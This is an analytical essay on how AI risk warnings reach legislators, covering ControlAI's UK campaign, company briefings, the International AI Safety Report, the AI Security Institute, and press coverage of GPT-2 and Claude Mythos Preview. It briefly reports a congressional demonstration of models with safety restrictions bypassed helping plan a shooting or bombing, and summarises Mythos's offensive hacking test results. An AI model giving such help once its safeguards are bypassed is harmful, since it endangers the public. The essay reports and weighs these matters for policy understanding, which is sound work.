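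The statement the supporters signed notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It contains no dates or probabilities, so an MP who expects superintelligence in 2030 and one who doubts it will arrive this century could both sign it. ControlAI also tells parliamentarians that superintelligence should be prohibited, but the statement does not mention a prohibition.

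lgonza and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. They belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft, so the comparison comes from outside the organisation but is not independent. They count 125 supporters between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, and report that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. In their view it is among the fastest and most efficient campaigns of its kind in recent British history.

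Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, is probably the closest match to ControlAI. It won the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, or about 45 a year, against ControlAI's 94. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures and roughly 46 members of the Lords, so the comparison is different if only MPs are counted.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
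|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

The other five campaigns are harder to compare, since several counted things like councillors' pledges or membership of parliamentary groups. In the table, ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. But it had a harder start, since most of the public had never heard of superintelligence, whereas 61% already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began. The Big Ask also had more parliamentary staff than ControlAI, which had about three, and asked MPs only to sign a motion. ControlAI seems to have recruited MPs at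 an ordinary pace for a successful campaign, which is still remarkable for a small group with an unfamiliar and alarming message.

Most of those supporters are not ministers. Over roughly the same period, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Both writers acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But a backbencher who believes a campaigner's forecast may have to persuade a minister who has mostly heard from the companies.

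### What companies show in private

AI companies can brief lawmakers on systems that outsiders have not seen. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the two companies gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff in spring 2026 on new models with strong hacking abilities. These included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had held back from general release. OpenAI had also briefed several other committees and the White House that week. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, was also holding private roundtables with technology executives.

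A classified briefing from an AI company can include details of weaknesses that attackers could use, and it reaches staff early enough to prepare. However, outside researchers and legislators without access cannot check what the company said. The company also chooses which results to present. A staffer with no other source has to trust the company's account or ask another agency to test the model.

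At another briefing shortly before, committee members watched a demonstration of how AI models with their safety restrictions bypassed could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it very scary. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was struck by how easily anyone could obtain the tools, and said Congress was "light years behind".

The demonstration alarmed both men without a forecast because it showed what was already possible. That makes it persuasive and hard to dismiss as speculation. But a demonstration shows only that something can happen. Members still needed to know how often such an attempt succeeds and how much more it offers than an ordinary web search, which they could not learn by watching for a few minutes.

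### A roundtable in Congress

A hearing or roundtable lets lawmakers question several experts at once while the public watches. In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held one on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", with company executives, academics and policy specialists. The Associated Press reports that each member raised a different concern. James Walkinshaw asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons about pornography that uses a person's likeness, and John McGuire about AI refusing lethal military action on moral grounds. Yassamin Ansari raised the war with Iran and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

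Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, came closest to asking for a forecast when he asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might lead to "our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

Atkinson's answer is clear and honest, but it is consistent with a probability of 0.01% or 30%, and the case for funding research is very different in those two cases. Crane could have learned more by asking each panellist for a probability and a date, but members at such events have little time and many constituents' concerns to raise. AP's short account also leaves out much of what the panel said, and most voters who heard about the event will have heard only an account like this.

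Researchers at a roundtable mostly learn what lawmakers care about. Only one of the concerns AP reports was about extinction, and most were about harms voters could already see. A researcher who arrives with a forecast about 2030 has to connect it to one of those concerns within a few minutes.

### The International AI Safety Report

Synthesis reports collect the evidence so that a minister does not have to choose between experts. For the *International AI Safety Report*, a team of more than 30 writers, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, drafts the chapters, and specialists review them. The writers decide which comments to accept from the national nominees, companies and other reviewers. The report states that the writers had full discretion over its content, and that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government, or even of the chair.

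The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The writers' independence therefore depends more on editorial control than on distance from governments. This arrangement lets officials use the report without seeming to side with a campaign or a company.

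Bengio and his colleagues aim to help policymakers through the evidence dilemma by setting out what researchers know and where evidence is missing. In the 2026 edition, they narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI, where they think careful analysis is most useful. They also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

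The summary, which is all that many ministers will read, says it is plausible that progress will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, but does not say which is most likely. This is defensible for a group whose members disagree, but it gives officials planning a two-year programme very little help. They have to find the forecasts in the main text or ask someone else to.

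The report also goes out of date quickly. It appeared on 3 February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 40% in those two months. By the following February, when another annual edition would be due, the horizon would be almost ten times as long as at the cut-off. The writers published an interim update in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts the full 2026 edition at 220 pages, so more frequent editions would give readers even more to read.

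In the same interview Bengio argued for an international agreement on AI. He was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, but listeners may miss the distinction. He also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel published its early findings on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The panel covers a wider range of subjects, including education, culture and human rights, and is meant for every UN member state. Its press release describes much the same evidence dilemma.

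### Government testing institutes

A government can also employ its own researchers to test models. The British AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, so officials hear its findings from colleagues. It can also test what officials need to know, even if no company would choose to. For example, it compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. Recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister can use this gap to estimate roughly how long she has to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model.

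On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, and the government published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to a summary by the business publication Inc. Russia, they warned that using AI to develop AI could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. They had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems. They acknowledged that they did not know when or by how much progress would accelerate, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow it.

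Few warnings reach the person in charge more directly, and this one arrived with its date and uncertainty intact. But much of the evidence came from the companies' own assessments, including OpenAI's estimate that each of its researchers now directs AI work each day equal to nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors also pointed out that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn about new abilities late.

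The institute can test unreleased models only because developers have agreed to let it. In September 2026, reports based on anonymous sources claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute confirmed nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that this followed weeks of talks with the US government and the companies.

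Narayan conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last. An institute in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. None of these accounts shows that the institute has softened a finding as a result, but a legislator could reasonably ask whether it would keep its access after a very critical finding.

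### Open letters

ControlAI shows parliamentarians a single-sentence statement from 2023 that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez describes parliamentarians reading down the list and remarking on the names they recognise.

An open letter shows a lawmaker who is worried but not why. The signatories may have different dangers in mind, and one may put the chance at 1% while another puts it at 50%. Adding reasons and dates would probably have lost some of them. Because the sentence sets no date for any danger, campaigners could still use it in 2026, but nobody can score it as a forecast.

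### Speed, independence and reach

Synthesis reports are a more trustworthy source on a whole field than company briefings, but they take too long to produce for an official who needs to know about a new model this month.

| Channel | Speed | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company briefing | Can precede a model's release | None from the company | A few members and staff |
| Campaign briefing | As fast as the campaign can get meetings | Free of the companies, but committed to a policy | One office at a time |
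| Hearing or roundtable | Can follow the news within weeks | Depends on whom the committee invites | Members present, then the press |
| Synthesis report | Yearly, with occasional updates | Writers control the text; governments and companies comment | Many governments, though few people read it all |
| Testing institute | Before release, if developers allow it | Part of a government; relies on developers for access | Mainly its own government |
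| Open letter | Quick to write and slow to expire | Signatories may include company heads | Anyone who sees the names |

A lawmaker who hears the same warning through several channels has good reason to take it more seriously if the sources reached their views independently. Suppose she puts the chance of some danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears a warning from a source that is three times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Four independent sources of that quality would multiply her original odds by 81 and bring her to 90%. If three of the four are just repeating the fourth, she should stay at 25%.

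These channels overlap. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. To show that the danger is real, ControlAI cites the statement, the 2025 edition of the report, and a speech in which a British minister quoted the report. Its listeners may count these as three independent authorities, though Bengio is connected to the first two and the speech adds little to the report. The report still represents much more than Bengio's opinion, because it draws on more than 100 experts.

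Data can reach officials the same way. According to Inc. Russia, the letter to the prime minister includes Anthropic's figure that its Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026. If a prime minister hears this from Anthropic and then from his own institute, both accounts still rest on the company's assessment of itself.

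## How the press reports new capabilities: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The parliamentarians ControlAI briefed often asked to keep the newspaper articles they were shown. Lawmakers who never get a briefing may have only press coverage to rely on. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. In April 2026 Anthropic did much the same with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. News outlets summed up both decisions as "too dangerous to release".

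### How a claim becomes a story

A company chooses when to announce a model, and it can brief selected reporters beforehand under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The embargo gives reporters time to read the technical material, but it also makes their stories appear at the same time. Their main source is usually the company's own post, because few outsiders have used the model. Editors often write the headline separately from the article, and a headline has no room for test conditions. Outside tests take days or months, and by then many readers have stopped following the story.

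SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* says that if you open three news sites after a big model launch, the stories will probably look familiar. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), the media scholar Rasmus Nielsen says industry sources tend to lead the coverage and reporters often take claims about what AI can do or might do later at face value. David Reid, a professor of AI in Liverpool, rated media reporting on AI about two out of ten. These are informed opinions rather than counts of who gets quoted.

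Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who spoke to Columbia Journalism Review about coverage of ChatGPT, described a hype cycle that begins when a new technology raises wild expectations. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) argues that news organisations can gain attention by either adopting hype or resisting it, and that their coverage of a technology can make them look innovative. By this account, an outlet that mocks an announcement may benefit as much as one that repeats it, so sceptical articles need checking too.

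### What OpenAI wrote and what reporters received

GPT-2 was a program trained to predict the next word in a text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. The company released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

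OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-2's limits in its post. The model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI did not use the words "too dangerous" in the post. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, so it hoped only to gain time for discussion.

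Selected journalists received an email about GPT-2 under embargo. According to The Next Web, about half of the email covered the model and the other half covered the ethics of releasing AI systems in general. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had got early access while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

The stories appeared on the same day, and many of the headlines were about an AI too dangerous to release, though The Next Web considered most of the articles quite thorough. TechCentral.ie's less dramatic headline, *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* (2019), quoted OpenAI's reason and was still easy to understand.

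The headlines presented OpenAI's precaution as a finding that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, and that they were more worried about text generators in general.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" was still in use in April 2026, when The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put it in quotation marks as something OpenAI had declared. The Next Web had earlier overstated the opposite case, writing that the system was clearly not too dangerous, although outside researchers had barely begun to test it.

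### The researchers' objections and Howard's partial defence

Many language researchers were angry at OpenAI, and Packt Hub collected some of their posts. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and objected that other groups were doing similar work. Mark Riedl thought the research was good but said that withholding GPT-2 inflated its importance, prevented replication and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. Yann LeCun jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human can also spread fake news.

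Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the techniques behind models like GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, distinguished the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special from the complaint that OpenAI had no reason except publicity to withhold it.

He rejected the first complaint. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model, but every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it. He had warned about misuse for some time, and people took the problem seriously only once they could see what was possible.

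Howard was undecided on the second complaint. OpenAI had not published the cost of training, so he estimated it. The earlier model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so 80 processors might train it in a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after trial and error. He concluded that withholding the model would delay a replication by at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. However, it would also keep the model from small organisations that might study it or build defences, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own.

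Lowe, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, also defended the discussion without fully defending the decision. A doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, he admitted that nobody outside the company could rule out publicity as the main motive. But he thought an unlimited supply of human-quality text would be harmful, and found it hard to judge whether GPT-2 could produce it. Few of the headlines reflected both views.

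### The staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions step by step so that it could watch for misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Possible misuses, but no evidence of actual misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
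| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI's partners tested whether readers found GPT-2's text credible, which gave more direct evidence than the samples published in February. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out some of the generated texts, as a propagandist might. By November, readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

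Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. So OpenAI had evidence that misuse was possible, but no evidence that it was common. The company admitted it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and machines wrote 1% of a million posts, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. People would have written about five in six flagged posts.

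The claim about GPT-2 itself has held up poorly. The Decoder writes that the feared harms never occurred, probably in part because alternatives were already available. Misuse did not surge after the full release, so the nine-month delay probably prevented little. In 2019, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release was much use for work so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent.

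OpenAI's predictions about the future of text generators have held up much better. It expected them to become more coherent and easier to steer, and in August 2019 it predicted that the problems of large models would grow. The first prediction was plainly right, as ChatGPT users can see, but the evidence on harm is less clear. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, lists mass disinformation, delusions and suicides among the harms linked to ChatGPT, but he does not document them there. A legislator who remembers only that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless knows very little about its successors.

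### How Mythos became news

The press learned of Mythos because Anthropic mistakenly left a draft blog post about it in a publicly searchable data store. On 26 March 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic testing new AI model with 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) reported on the draft, in which the company warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Although the story began with a leak, this first description of the model still came from Anthropic, through the draft and a spokesperson who confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change".

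Some reporters repeated that description without saying where it came from. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, SecurityWeek wrote in its own voice that Mythos was a step change and not an incremental improvement. Quartz (2026) attributed its claim to Anthropic, writing that "the company says" the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tools had run the faulty line five million times.

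Anthropic gave technical details only for flaws that developers had already fixed. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the details. The hash will let Anthropic prove later that it had those details in April, without helping attackers. Keeping the details secret was reasonable, but nobody could use a hash at the time to judge whether a flaw was real or serious, so reporters had to take most of the claim on trust.

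Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The company had also briefed congressional staff.

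Scientific American, in a subheading, attributed to Anthropic the idea that Mythos Preview was "too dangerous to release", though the company's announcement did not use those words. The paraphrase was closer to the truth than it had been for GPT-2 in 2019, because Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available and wanted better safeguards before releasing any model of that class.

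### What changed in the retelling

Some of the claims became stronger as other writers repeated them. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* opens by describing an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth. Anthropic had claimed to find flaws in every major operating system, which is alarming but does not mean that the model can take over any given machine.

Other coverage repeated the test results but left out the test conditions. The Decoder reported that in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced a working exploit (a way to take advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos 181 times. *Against credulous AI hype* objects to a similar retelling because Anthropic had used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of its critical defences. The comparison between the models may still be fair, since both were tested on the same setup,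 but the success rate doesn't apply to the browser people use.

Reporters also had to read a technical document of about 245 pages. Scientific American reported that Mythos beat its predecessor by 31 percentage points on a mathematics contest. The Decoder gave the scores as 97.6% and 42.3%, a gap of about 55 points, so at least one of the two reports must be wrong.

Press reports changed sceptics' words in the same way. In his first post on Claude Mythos, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". TelecomLive's *Claude Mythos overhyped?* credited the phrase to Marcus in its headline. Marcus had praised Anthropic's restraint in that post, and argued that governments should oversee such releases because nobody outside the company could separate real concern from marketing.

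### Was Mythos near the trend?

Marcus soon became more critical. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that the tests had been easier than real life, that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that "we were played". In May, he added that Mythos was close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

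He took that from an analysis by Ramez Naam. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, summarises the analysis as finding that Mythos rose well above the trend for Anthropic's own models, mainly because those models had trailed OpenAI's, and that Mythos was only narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the analysis was meaningful.

Even if Naam was right, a general index is a poor test of a claim about cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws it already knows about, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in exploiting such flaws.

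The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so people were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, which supports Marcus's second point. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. The project's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

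Marcus's case was good on finding flaws but poor on exploiting them, which was Anthropic's main worry. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, made a similar argument from a single benchmark, on which Mythos scored 83.1% and its predecessor 66.6%. He considered this solid incremental progress. But the share of tasks the model failed had fallen by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark was nearly exhausted and no longer distinguished well between strong models.

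### The British tests

Within about a week of the announcement, officials and reporters had an independent check. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

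No one defended the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

Reporters could lead with Claude Mythos's success or with the doubts about it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the success, though its headline specified that the networks were "weakly defended". Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, led with the doubts and considered the question unsettled. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* included both in its headline. All three were accurate, but a minister who saw only one could come away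 reassured or alarmed, depending on which.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos appeared to have gained new abilities in a month. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, so the institute had apparently tested an earlier version first. Chance could also easily explain the difference between three and six successes in ten attempts, although the results on the second simulation also suggest that the newer version was stronger.

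The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Nobody could yet tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

### The two cases compared

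Jack Clark handled the GPT-2 announcement as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, which made it easy for journalists to compare GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, contrasts OpenAI's general precaution about a system it did not understand with Anthropic's specific findings. The developer Simon Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified this time.

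| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the day | Text samples, a paper and a small version anyone could run | Details of a few fixed flaws, benchmark scores, and hashes for many other flaws |
| Early outside checks | Partners' studies, reported after about six months | A government test within about a week |
| Later outcome | Full release after nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse | A restricted public version after two months; a clear advance in exploiting flaws, a less certain one in finding them |

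The later outcome is more informative for GPT-2 than for Claude Mythos Preview, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and people could see what happened. Anthropic has released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview only with limits.

*Behold Mythos!* describes how Claude Fable 5, the general-use version, restricts what users can do to an unprecedented degree. Most attackers never had the unrestricted model, so the absence of a wave of attacks is weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated.

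### What a reporter could have asked

In February 2019, the most useful question reporters could have asked OpenAI was whether it was worried about GPT-2 or about later systems. OpenAI later said it meant text generators in general, and most of the headlines would have been different if it had said so at the time. Reporters could also have asked how long it would take someone else to build the same model and how much it would cost. Howard worked out a rough answer within a day from public prices. Lowe wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried before choosing the examples it published, since readers can't judge a good sample without knowing how many bad ones there were.

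Anthropic had evidence but could not show most of it, so reporters needed to ask it different questions. They could have asked how many of the flaws an outsider had confirmed, which defences the company had switched off in its tests, and how much people had helped the model. Asking which version of the model each outside tester had received would have prevented some of the confusion in May. They could also have asked how many of the same flaws the previous model would have found with the same budget, which Epoch AI still could not answer from the public evidence two months later.

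## Why warnings from AI companies are read as marketing

Critics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and some later suspected Anthropic of the same over Claude Mythos Preview. Employees and chief executives of AI companies had also warned that people could lose control of the technology. In September 2026, President Trump shared the critics' suspicion and called such fears a hoax.

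People who distrust these warnings suspect different motives. Some think the companies use fear to make their products look powerful. Others think the companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than the harm AI does now. Evidence against one accusation can support another. For example, a company that lobbies for a strict law is probably doing more than advertising, but it may well be trying to shut out competitors.

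### Three accusations

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and objects only that they are frightening. Vice applied the idea to predictions that AI will destroy humanity and suggested that people who make them are selling something. Alexander (2026), who rejects this argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, summarizes it as the claim that customers will assume an AI smart enough to kill everyone can also handle their office work.

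Some critics also read the 2023 statement on extinction risk as marketing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were bluffing, like people who shout "hold me back!", but added that most of them meant well.

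Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, extends the accusation to politicians who consider themselves the industry's opponents. Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years, a figure that came from ChatGPT. Scherer thinks such warnings help inflate a financial bubble by repeating the industry's claim that AI will soon transform everything. He argues that language models only produce plausible text and that linking them into agents does not make them more reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the British tests in which Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack. But he could still be right about a crash, because many data centres are financed with loans that fall due within a few years, and a crash would only require AI to earn money more slowly than investors expect.

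The second accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, compared the AI companies to AT&T, which he said sought regulation in 1913 to eliminate competitors and got a 70-year monopoly. Mark MacCarthy, who has studied competition policy for decades, told The National that he did not think the comparison quite fitted the AI industry.

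A rule can favour large firms without creating a monopoly. If every developer has to pay $5 million for an audit, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and half for a start-up with $10 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by applying the rule only to the most powerful models. In 2023 Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related objection to proposals for licensing AI developers, telling VentureBeat that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as the people who should write the rules. He also noted that OpenAI could still threaten to leave the European Union if it disliked the rules there.

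The third accusation is that the warnings distract people. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, has called alarm about extinction a distraction from more pressing threats. Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech researcher who criticised OpenAI over GPT-2, told VentureBeat that attention and research money are limited, even though worry is not. If he is right, even a sincere warning can distract people, so critics can make this accusation without alleging a bad motive.

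### What an interested warning is worth

Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, pointed out in 2023 that charities warning about extinction depend on donors who believe in the danger, and that researchers like him get funding by promising benefits. Almost everyone who speaks about AI therefore has an interest of some kind, so ignoring all interested parties would leave few people to consult.

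Bayes' rule gives a better way to discount them. Let *d* be the probability of danger before the warning, *a* the share of dangerous cases in which the source warns, and *b* the share of safe cases in which it warns anyway. After a warning, the probability of danger is

*da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*).

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous. A company that profits from alarm warns about 90 of the dangerous models and 540 of the 900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 630 warnings are right, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 14%. A source with nothing to gain might warn about 90 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, so its warning would raise the probability to 50%.

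| Source | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Gains nothing | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Warns about everything | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never silent |
| Hides real dangers | 30% | 60% | 5% | 16% |

Discounting a warning heavily is rational when the source would probably have given it anyway. But in the first three rows, the probability never falls below 10% after a warning. A legislator who decides that a warning is marketing should go back to what she believed before she heard it, rather than conclude that the model is safe.

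She could reach that conclusion only if she thought companies warned more often about safe models than about dangerous ones, as in the last row. A company with a dangerous model might indeed keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. But anyone who thinks companies behave this way should be alarmed when a company says nothing, and few people who dismiss warnings react to silence that way.

Reassurances from people with a stake in AI deserve the same skepticism as warnings from AI companies. Jensen Huang, who has accused worried people of having a "God complex", runs Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, says he isn't worried, and according to Alexander he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Both would have reason to sound calm even if the danger were real, so their calm is weak evidence of safety.

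### When the listener is a rival

AI companies also have to decide whether to believe each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning has to consider that its rival may be exaggerating to slow it down.

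One result of the model is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history, so it can stay stuck after conditions change. In the model, each laboratory fears losing its place in the race and therefore requires too high a level of risk before it will act. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action.

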